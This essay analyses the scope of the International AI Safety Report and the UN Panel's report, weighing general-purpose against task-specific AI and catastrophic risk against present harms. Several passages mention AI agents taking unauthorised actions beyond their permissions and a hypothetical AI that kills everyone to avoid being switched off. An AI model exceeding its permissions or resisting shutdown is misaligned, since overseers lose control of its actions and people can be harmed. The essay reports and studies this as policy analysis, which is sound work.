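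Defenders of the restriction can reply that the report still covered the harm. The 2025 edition has a section on bias, and general-purpose models can discriminate in the same settings. In the interim edition, Bengio names healthcare, recruitment and lending as areas where these models' biased outputs create risks. Researchers are starting to study this, and the United Nations report cites work by Zollo and colleagues (2025) on testing generative AI for discrimination.

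Evidence that a language model ranks job applicants unfairly doesn't show whether a ministry's ten-year-old scoring program treats claimants unfairly, because the two systems learned from different data and an auditor would test them in different ways.

The deeper objection is that risk depends on use as well as capability. In the United Nations report, the Panel's members give the example of a general-purpose model that might write up a doctor's notes and also answer a patient's question about a possible illness. "The technology is identical, but the stakes are not", they write. They conclude that evaluators have to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and setting. By this standard, a crude scoring model that an agency uses to stop payments automatically when scores are high can be more dangerous than a frontier chatbot that only drafts emails.

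For some harms, though, a system's capabilities limit what it can do, however it is used. The same report describes a frontier model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine. A program that reads mammograms cannot find such a flaw, no matter who uses it or how.

Capability is a reasonable criterion for choosing which systems to cover when assessing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a poor one for discrimination, where much depends on how much power an office gives to the software. By restricting a report to the most capable general-purpose AI, its organisers therefore largely determine which harms it can examine well, even if they never discuss harms directly.

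### What the UN Panel did with a broader mandate

The UN Panel's members could have covered more than general-purpose AI. At the launch of their report, the Secretary-General described their job as assessing AI's real impacts "across economies and societies", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). They nevertheless call foundation models (large, broadly trained models on which many products run) and general-purpose AI the "main topic" of their report, and add that organisations are now deploying these systems at scale. This emphasis on deployment differs from Bengio's, which was on the speed of progress and the lack of study.

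The panel was free to cover all civilian AI, but its report ended up close to the Safety Report's subject. This gives some support to the argument that a narrower scope is more manageable, especially as the panel's members had only about four months. Some people worked on both reports, which may also help explain the similarity.

The report covers task-specific AI most fully in its section on science, health, education and agriculture, one of seven on particular domains. The section's main finding is that "purpose-built, task-specific AI" is delivering measurable gains, provided that local infrastructure and trained people are in place. Elsewhere the members explain that such benefits are measurable when the task is well defined, the data are available and institutions can deploy the system deliberately. Researchers can count the cancers that an AI system finds or misses when it reads mammograms,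 but it is much harder to measure the value of a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to tax returns.

The label "task-specific" fits the mammography software in that section and the software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, which appears elsewhere in the report, but it doesn't fit all the health examples under the same finding. A triage assistant in a national health app runs on GigaChat, a Russian language model. The tool for community health workers in Rwanda is a chatbot built on a language model, and a clinical support tool in Kenya uses generative AI. The Safety Report's definition would make all three general-purpose because of the models inside them. The Panel's members seem to be sorting products by the job each was designed to do.

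Even with that correction, a general-purpose scope leaves out much of the evidence on benefits. It would exclude cancer screening, eye screening and many systems that forecast crop failures, while still covering the triage assistant, the Rwandan chatbot and AlphaFold 3. The gap is less visible in the Safety Report, which was never meant to assess benefits comprehensively. But if a future edition added a chapter on benefits and still covered only general-purpose AI, the chapter would omit some of the best-measured cases.

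The Panel's broader approach has the opposite problem, because its executive summary doesn't identify which benefits come from which kind of AI. The Panel describes progress in conversation, coding and expert-level reasoning, then writes that "these gains" have unlocked useful applications, including earlier detection of breast cancer. Yet a program that reads mammograms doesn't need to converse or write code. A few paragraphs later, the Panel discusses the risk of losing control of AI agents. It doesn't weigh better screening against that risk, but the summary does little to stop readers from doing so. That comparison would be a mistake, because a hospital can buy the screening software without anybody building a more autonomous agent.

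### Specialised products and agents

The Safety Report's distinction between general-purpose and specialised AI was easiest to apply when general-purpose AI mostly meant a chatbot and specialised software mostly contained a specialised model. That was already changing when the first full edition came out. Bengio noted in January 2025 that companies were building AI into search engines, legal databases and tools that support clinical decisions. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers often adapt general-purpose models to particular fields. Their examples of general-purpose AI include robotics systems and agents such as Claude Code, which writes software.

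The definition still works here, because it depends on the model inside the product, but the justification for it is weaker. A triage chatbot is in scope because it contains a language model, but it has only one job, and it may also have a regulator where medical law covers software. Two of the arguments for leaving out task-specific AI therefore apply to it almost as well as to a mammogram reader. The scope also grows whenever a vendor replaces an old model with a language model. If a welfare agency made that change next year, its fraud scores would come within the Safety Report's scope, even though nobody had decided that welfare fraud was now important.

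Classifying a product is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing what is in it. Bengio observes that companies often share only limited information about their general-purpose systems, and a firm that sells scoring software may say even less about what it bought and from whom. A journalist investigating a wrongful accusation of fraud may be unable to find out whether a language model was involved.

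The Safety Report can cover agents that use task-specific tools, because the combined system runs on a general-purpose model. For example, a language model might plan an experiment, use a narrow protein-design program for one step, then read the result and decide what to do next. The design program could be out of scope on its own, but the Safety Report should examine the whole system because the danger may come from the combination, with the agent supplying the planning that a novice lacks. The Panel's rule about evaluating the deployed system leads to the same conclusion more directly.

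The distinction between general-purpose AI and other AI still works for software that contains no general-purpose model, including many of the scoring and face-matching programs behind the older evidence on discrimination. But it no longer separates general products from specialised ones, and readers who take "general-purpose AI" to mean "chatbots" will misjudge what the Safety Report covers. The Safety Report could keep its restriction to general-purpose AI and still prevent much of this confusion by listing the uses it examined. An official responsible for welfare or policing could then tell whether to look elsewhere.

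## Catastrophic risk against present harms

An assessment limited to general-purpose AI can still cover very different harms. The same language model might help a novice make a pathogen and might also rank job applicants unfairly. Some researchers argue that governments most need international study of dangers that are both severe and uncertain. Their critics answer that speculation about those dangers draws attention away from harms people are already suffering.

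### How the dispute became public

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the most extreme catastrophic risk. Much of the debate uses the slightly wider term "existential risk", which also covers any decline from which humanity could never recover.

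Objections began before the statement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind language models, had just left Google to warn about where AI was heading. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and turn to today's problems.

At the end of the month, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, a war with a nuclear threat and a changing climate. It said that if the signatories really thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair test of sincerity only for people who think the danger is immediate. Someone who thinks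 it is ten years away can consistently keep the data centres open and want research to start now, though a company head who is speeding up the danger still needs to justify doing so.

In June the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), they dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price, a philosopher, is not a neutral source on the editorial, which he considers close to reckless.

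The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published a more careful criticism in *Science* in July. In their opening paragraph, reprinted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they observe that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models.

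Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach to both current and potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means placing an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to. By that standard, testing whether a chatbot can list the steps for making a toxin is incomplete without also asking who could get the equipment. They objected to the methods of safety research at least as much as to its choice of harms.

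The broadest protest came on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, when more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and several trade union confederations among the signatories. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event and said it focused on remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They named four harms "in the here and now": firing by algorithm, loan decisions based on a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

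Much of this complaint was about who was invited. Kate Bell of the TUC, the federation of British unions, objected that working people were not represented, an objection that would apply equally to a closed summit on hiring software. Several of the letter's examples also usually involve task-specific AI, so a report on general-purpose AI could have missed them even without any focus on extinction. The signatories told Sunak that dealing with present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and did not ask him to choose between the two.

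On the summit's first day Kamala Harris, then US vice president, tried to bring the two sides together by calling for action on the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was uneasy even with this, because Harris's speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

### The case for severe, uncertain risks

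Irreversibility is the main reason to give catastrophic risks special treatment. A court can order a welfare office to repay someone whom its software wrongly accused, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Price proposes a general rule for such cases, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the relationship is simply proportional, a loss a thousand times greater can be ignored only at a probability a thousand times smaller.

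His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers thought the actual rate was nearer one in 100.

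Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. In an often-cited survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction, which is 500,000 times Price's limit. If the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times the limit. The comparison is loose, since one number is a rate per flight and the other is a guess about a whole technology, but no plausible correction would bring the estimate below the limit.

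Price also considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. He answers that it matters only when the claimed probabilities are tiny, and that the probabilities claimed for AI catastrophe are not.

The argument shows that an assessment should not omit catastrophic risk merely because it is unlikely, but it doesn't show that catastrophic risk should get most of the pages. Price's rule is a test of which dangers to take seriously, and present harms also meet it. He recommends a research community that works on short-term and long-term risks together.

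A further reason is that catastrophes cross borders. A government that supervises its own laboratories carefully is still exposed to a pathogen released elsewhere. Because other countries share the benefit of research into the danger, each government has an incentive to let others pay for it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends international monitoring for sudden catastrophes caused by AI, with controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

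This argument supports international regulation better than it supports limiting an international assessment. Welfare software is a national matter, but evidence about it is useful abroad. A ministry about to buy a fraud-scoring program can learn from another country's wrongful accusations.

The remaining reason is that evidence comes slowly. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies take months or years, and for an engineered pandemic the first conclusive evidence could be the pandemic itself. If an assessment covered only documented harms, it would include some dangers only when governments could no longer prevent them.

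Some of the people most worried about extinction don't want it grouped with other harms. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, saying that it is usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, likewise asks people to name the specific concern, such as deepfakes.

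Albergotti adds an analogy with the American workplace safety agency, which would do its job badly if it also had to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. But that agency inspects and enforces, whereas an assessment is a review with many authors, whose organisers can give biosecurity to one group of writers and lending to another. His objection does apply when there are too few writers, or when a broad report becomes too long for ministers to use. He also warns that mixing bioweapons with disputes over bias could draw the whole subject into party politics, and dividing the work among writers would not remove that risk.

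### The case for documented harms

People who start from documented harms don't need to estimate whether those harms will occur. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* gives the examples of people whom algorithms wrongly denied health cover or kept in custody, and of AI-enabled target selection in Gaza. Researchers can interview these people, inspect some of the records and find out whether an appeal procedure worked. (The targeting example is military, so it falls outside the UN Panel's mandate.)

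Part of the disagreement comes from the word "risk". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of one, the probability of one, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Her example of the last is a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice with an average liability cost of $500,000, which gives a risk of $5,000 per consultation. In the same calculation, even a small probability of extinction outweighs almost any ordinary harm, so the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

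Critics therefore focus on how likely catastrophe is. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) says an exclusive focus on existential risk is popular among safety researchers because the stakes are highest. It argues that human judgements of long-term catastrophic risk can be biased and poorly founded, so AI safety cannot be only about such risk.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges two publications from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reading, both assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He examines each step of their argument, in which AI improves itself at explosive speed, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethally wrong goals.

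Breaking the argument into links shows how doubts about each one combine. If each of the three links had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of 12.5%. That is too low to support "almost certainly", but it would still leave a danger far above Price's limit. To justify leaving catastrophe out of an assessment, a critic has to show that at least one link is close to impossible, not just that "almost certainly" is overconfident.

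There is also a dispute about what "AI safety" originally covered. Nelson told Albergotti that the field's foundational work always defined safety broadly, and that the British government narrowed it to technical issues with future systems. In Albergotti's own account, a small group concerned with catastrophe used the term for most of the past decade, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Both accounts could be partly right, since technology companies and people worried about extinction both used the word "safety", but neither settles what ministers need to read today.

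### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Each side accuses the other of displacing its concerns. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports academic ethicists' view that predictions of distant disaster distract the public from present risks. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he suspects people who work on bias of broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

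Researchers can test the ethicists' claim, at least for the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

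Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact. Only the June experiment asked all three questions, and the May one left out capability. If reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms, it should lower their ratings of those harms.

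The table shows the estimated effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value indicates how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
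| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger sample in June did not show the effect. A rough calculation from the June estimate and its unadjusted P value gives a range from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi state in their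 title that these narratives "do not distract", but the more cautious wording in their results, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, fits the figures better.

Participants also rated immediate harms above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and gave the two similar ratings for impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise report that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work, but their result conflicts with the view that extinction captures the public's attention.

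The experiments have a limitation that matters for scope, because Hoes and Gilardi asked participants directly about immediate harms and so reminded them that such harms exist. In ordinary life, distraction would often mean that people never encountered the subject, because an editor ran a story on extinction instead of one on loan decisions. Five headlines followed by a questionnaire cannot reproduce that, or the effect of reading such stories for years.

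### Experts' time, pages and money

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but money and experts' time are limited. A government cannot spend the same £100 million twice, and an expert who spends April writing a chapter about biological weapons cannot spend that month writing about hiring software.

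Lack of time did limit what the Safety Report covered. It was part of the reason Bengio left task-specific AI out of the interim edition. But that was a choice between kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that catastrophic topics displaced present harms.

The evidence from coverage is mixed on whether catastrophic risks displace present harms in these assessments. Bengio is the best-known advocate of studying catastrophic risk in them, yet the 2025 edition he chaired covered bias and privacy, and he co-chairs a UN Panel with working groups on child safety and human rights. His concern with catastrophe evidently did not prevent broad coverage. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which looks more like displacement, but only if the space or effort went to catastrophic topics instead.

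When a company expands safety research while cutting trust and safety teams, as Lazar and Nelson observe, it can look as if the cuts paid for the research. But the company might have cut those teams anyway to save money, and it might fund the research from a budget that would never have gone to them. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team, which is hard to square with the idea that safety research is taking money from such teams. Establishing displacement would require budgets and staff numbers from before and after, plus a reasonable account of what the organisation would otherwise have done. For the British taskforce, that means asking whether the £100 million would have gone to work on discrimination if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

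Governments have also asked a single organisation to cover both catastrophic risks and present harms. According to Albergotti, the American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, but the mandate doesn't show how many people worked on each subject.

The United Nations has asked experts about their concerns more directly. For *Governing AI for humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body commissioned an AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which it calls the most comprehensive global horizon scan of AI risks to date, and a separate scan of opportunities. It also consulted more than 2,000 people across all regions, a much wider group than the guests at Bletchley, and received over 250 written submissions. A survey like the Pulse Check is better evidence about experts than an experiment on the public, but it measures what concerns them, which doesn't determine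 what they work on. A specialist could rank biological attack as the worst danger and still spend the year on hospital software because data are available for it.

### Attempts to dissolve the opposition

*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, argues that work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk, and the Bletchley letter contains a version of this argument. This is true of some measures, such as independent testing and a duty to report incidents, which would help with both biased and dangerous models. But other measures address mainly one kind of harm, such as screening synthetic DNA orders to stop a pathogen or giving loan applicants a way to appeal. An assessment still has to decide how much space to give each kind of harm where the work doesn't overlap.

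Another way is to change the definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best conception of the field has no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. This helps with cases such as cyberattacks, which range from a stolen password to a failed power grid, but it doesn't help organisers decide how many authors to recruit for each end of the range.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, which kills everyone to avoid being switched off and to obtain materials. An *accumulative* existential risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

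In her account of the accumulative route, different AI systems cause local damage, some of which spreads through connected parts of society, such as markets and political institutions. The effects then reinforce each other. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Society becomes less able to correct itself, and past some threshold a modest shock can have enormous effects. If this is right, people who study surveillance or disinformation are already studying existential risk, and there is no need to choose between the two subjects.

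Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to individuals has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and mass unemployment has destabilised the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents at once. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence for her claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable.

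The scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, is a problem for the attempt to unite the two sides because it is already a catastrophic risk by anyone's definition. Her list of accumulating dangers also includes biosecurity threats. Without these severe items, it is much less clear that the others would end in collapse. The scenario may therefore support only the weaker claim that present harms would make a catastrophe worse, rather than cause one.

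The approach also changes why present harms matter. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. On her account, an assessment concerned with existential risk should cover disinformation if it weakens a society's ability to respond to a crisis. Wrongly refusing benefits to one family might not weaken anything beyond that family. Many of the groups that signed the Bletchley letter would say the refusal still belongs in an assessment because it harmed the family.

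The theory has practical gaps, most of which Kasirzadeh acknowledges. She lists as open problems how to identify disruptions that have become critical, how to map the ways risks combine, and how to quantify the total risk. Without a threshold for when a disruption is critical, an author cannot say whether this year's deepfakes are a step towards collapse or a serious harm that societies will absorb. Her proposal to give both routes equal attention is a reasonable default, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

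In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such scenarios hardly fight back. He makes the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI outperforms them. According to Jedlička, all the feedback in these accounts reinforces the danger. Real societies also produce strikes, bans and political movements, which could slow the process, reverse it or turn it into open conflict.

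This criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly overstated. Her account includes citizens who resist surveillance, although their resistance only provokes more of it, and she allows for partial recoveries. She argues that these recoveries fall short because accumulating damage reduces society's capacity to correct itself, but she doesn't explain how anyone could tell when that capacity is about to fail. An assessment that used her framework would have to study what slows the accumulation of damage (courts, unions, regulators) as well as what drives it.

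Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work neglects harms that have no single dramatic moment. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and acceptable, but over months the replies might make other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and offer no evidence that it happens generally. They also note a study in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

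They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see: nothing striking happens that people could report, the chatbot's influence is difficult to separate from the rest of a person's life, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. Testing individual answers cannot establish whether these harms are occurring.

This weakens one argument on each side. The slow emergence of evidence can't be a reason to favour catastrophes alone, because evidence of gradual psychological harm also emerges slowly. Starting with documented harms favours harms that leave good records. A wrongful dismissal may leave a letter and a tribunal case, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves neither. Li and colleagues don't rank accumulating harms above existential threats. They ask only that less visible harms be taken just as seriously.

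### What unauthorised action by agents changes

In 2023 the signatories of the Bletchley letter could treat loss of control as speculation about remote risks. The evidence that followed came mostly from laboratory tests, but by 2026 there were also documented real-world incidents of AI agents taking actions nobody had authorised.

The incidents that caused damage are present harms. They are also the kind of event that safety researchers had warned about, so an author can no longer separate documented harms from loss of control. Even an assessment restricted to documented harms would now have to cover agents that exceed their permissions.

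The incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe. An incident counts as loss of control only if people cannot readily regain control, so one in which operators notice the agent and stop it does not qualify. Researchers should record how long an agent acted before anyone noticed, what it took to stop it, and whether it resisted. Those details are better evidence about the chance of a worse event than a count of incidents is.

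In El Louadi's chain, the incidents are mainly evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals that their operators did not intend. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will improve itself at explosive speed or become superintelligent. Price's argument hardly depended on them, since he thought the danger worth taking seriously at far lower probabilities. They matter more to readers who had accepted his reasoning in principle but wanted to see something happen outside a laboratory first.

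The incidents also don't settle how much space an assessment should give to other harms. An agent exceeding its permissions is no reason to care less about a person kept in custody because of an algorithm. The incidents could even worsen the neglect that Li and colleagues describe, because a security breach usually has a date and leaves logs, so it is easier to write up than months of bad advice. Which incidents reach an assessment also depends on who detects and discloses them. Developers control many of the records, and an author who relies on public reports will undercount incidents at the companies that look for them least carefully.

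## What the 2026 Safety Report removed and why

The January 2025 Safety Report had sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration, and the global divide in AI research and development. The February 2026 edition has no section on any of them. Most of these topics concern present harms or broad social effects, so their removal is the best available test of whether covering catastrophic risk causes an assessment to drop other subjects.

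### The two risk chapters compared

The page counts below come from the contents lists of the two editions. They are only a rough guide, because the amount of text per page may differ.

| Section in the 2025 edition | Pages | Section in the 2026 edition | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | 5 | AI-generated content and criminal activity | 5 |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 5 | Influence and manipulation | 7 |
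| Cyber offence | 7 | Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | Biological and chemical risks | 7 |
| Reliability issues | 4 | Reliability challenges | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | None | – |
| Loss of control | 10 | Loss of control | 8 |
| Labour market risks | 9 | Labour market impacts | 5 |
| Global AI R&D divide | 4 | None | – |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | None | – |
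| Risks to the environment | 11 | None | – |
| Risks to privacy | 5 | None | – |
| Risks of copyright infringement | 5 | None | – |
| None | – | Risks to human autonomy | 7 |
| Impact of open-weight models | 8 | Moved to the chapter on risk management | 6 |

The six sections missing from the 2026 Safety Report filled about 38 of the 95 pages on risks in the 2025 report, or 40%. The 2026 report kept all four topics under malicious use, but only one of the six systemic risks.

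In the 2026 report, the three sections on catastrophic risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) shrank from a total of 26 pages to 22, and none of them got longer. Their share of the chapter still rose from 27% to 43%, because the chapter as a whole shrank by almost half. Page counts don't measure whether the writers put more effort into these sections.

Bias and privacy still appear in the 2026 Safety Report as examples in a table of reliability problems. Bengio and colleagues list "inaccurate and biased medical information" as a kind of hallucination (a false output that a model presents as fact), and they mention an agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool. Treating bias as a form of unreliability misses much of it, because the report defines reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. A hiring tool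 can do what an employer intends and still rank women below equally qualified men.

The 2026 Safety Report acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower than before and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the previous edition addressed. The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the R&D divide. Vaishnaw's foreword adds to the confusion by listing concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews, although the risk chapter has no section on it.

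### The stated reasons

Bengio and colleagues explain the change in the chair's foreword and a note on scope. They write that the change followed "extensive consultation", that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN Panel.

The consultation is the hardest of these reasons to assess because neither text names the participants or reports what they asked for, and there is no obvious public record of it.

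The advisory panel of government nominees probably had some part in the removals. IISD says the panel's tasks for this edition included shaping the scope, but Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Both could be true if the panel advised on scope during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and commented on technical content afterwards. The 2026 list of panel members also no longer includes a nominee from the United States.

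The lists of contributors are weak evidence of who wanted which changes. The number of civil-society reviewers rose from 19 to 30, and the additions include Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that examines algorithms for bias. Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, and Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits, were writers for the 2025 edition but are not in the 2026 writing group. Shutterstock, which has a stake in copyright because it sells stock images, reviewed the 2025 draft but not the 2026 one. These departures fit the change in topics, but the organisers may have stopped recruiting for subjects they had already dropped.

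Kasirzadeh joined the writing group for 2026, and Nelson remained a senior adviser. Both have argued for a broad view of AI safety, so the organisers did not exclude people who hold that view. Their participation does not show that they agreed with the narrower scope, since contributors do not have to endorse the report.

The argument from uncertainty is stronger. A careful review of weak evidence may help a government more than a summary of settled results that its own staff could find. Bengio and colleagues connect this to an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. They focused on the areas that scientists understand least because the dilemma is most acute there.

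Officials can be certain that a harm exists and still not know what to do about it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report states that no combination of techniques could fully resolve biased outputs or privacy violations, and that reducing bias can conflict with accuracy and privacy. A ministry choosing between two systems needs help with those trade-offs.

Leaving topics to the UN Panel would have been safer if the Panel had already been at work. Planning for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created the Panel, and the Assembly did not appoint the members until the month the edition came out. The organisers could expect such a panel because governments had agreed to one in the Global Digital Compact, but they could not know which topics its members would choose or how much they would write about each.

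Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The declaration supports the narrower scope but doesn't require it, because the 2025 edition covered all six topics under the same mandate.

### Applying the "emerging risks" test

Bengio and colleagues define "emerging risks" as those that "arise at the frontier" of general-purpose AI capabilities. A risk can meet this definition without being new, uncertain or severe, even though the term suggests dangers that are new or have yet to arrive. The definition doesn't specify how close the connection to those capabilities must be.

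A strict reading includes only risks that would mostly disappear if everyone went back to the models of a few years ago. Loss of control clearly qualifies, and so does much of the concern about AI that helps novices with biological weapons. A loose reading includes any risk that frontier models contribute to at all, which would cover nearly everything in the 2025 edition, including bias.

Uncertainty seems to be a second criterion, since Bengio and colleagues also say they focus on issues that "remain particularly uncertain". The table rates each risk on both criteria. The ratings are judgements based mainly on how the two editions describe each risk.

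| Topic | Link to frontier capabilities | Main uncertainty | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attack | Strong | How much AI helps attackers | In |
| Labour markets | Strong for future effects | Size and timing | In |
| Human autonomy | Partial | Long-term effects | In (new) |
| Intimate deepfakes | Weak | How common they are | In |
| Bias | Weak | How to reduce it without other costs | Out |
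| Privacy | Partial | How widespread violations are | Out |
| R&D divide and market concentration | Strong, because frontier models are so expensive | Effects on inequality and resilience | Out |
| Environment | Strong, through computing power | Total cost | Out |
| Copyright | Weak | What the law allows | Out |

Labour markets pass on both criteria. Economists disagree about future job losses largely because they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

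Intimate deepfakes are harder to explain. Better models have made fake images more convincing, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with four pictures of the same lecture, made by image generators released between 2022 and 2025. But they report that many tools for making harmful content are free or cheap and need no technical skill, and that pupils have used "nudify" apps on their classmates. These apps don't need the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues also note that sexual abuse material is harmful even when everyone knows that a computer generated it, so a fake can do harm without being convincing.

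Uncertainty also doesn't explain why the report treated deepfakes and bias differently. In 2025, Bengio listed intimate imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations together as harms that were "already well established". A year later, only the imagery still had a section. Nobody knows how common sexual deepfakes are. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them, but most other evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. The extent of privacy violations was also unclear. Bengio wrote that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations linked to general-purpose AI, which under the uncertainty criterion is a reason to keep looking.

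The report more likely kept deepfakes because they belong with fraud and blackmail. The section title now refers to "criminal activity" instead of "harm to individuals". Criminals clone voices to authorise bank transfers and fabricate nude images to extort money, so it would be odd for a chapter to cover only the first. Grouping harms by type of crime is a sensible way to organise a chapter, but the definition uses a different criterion.

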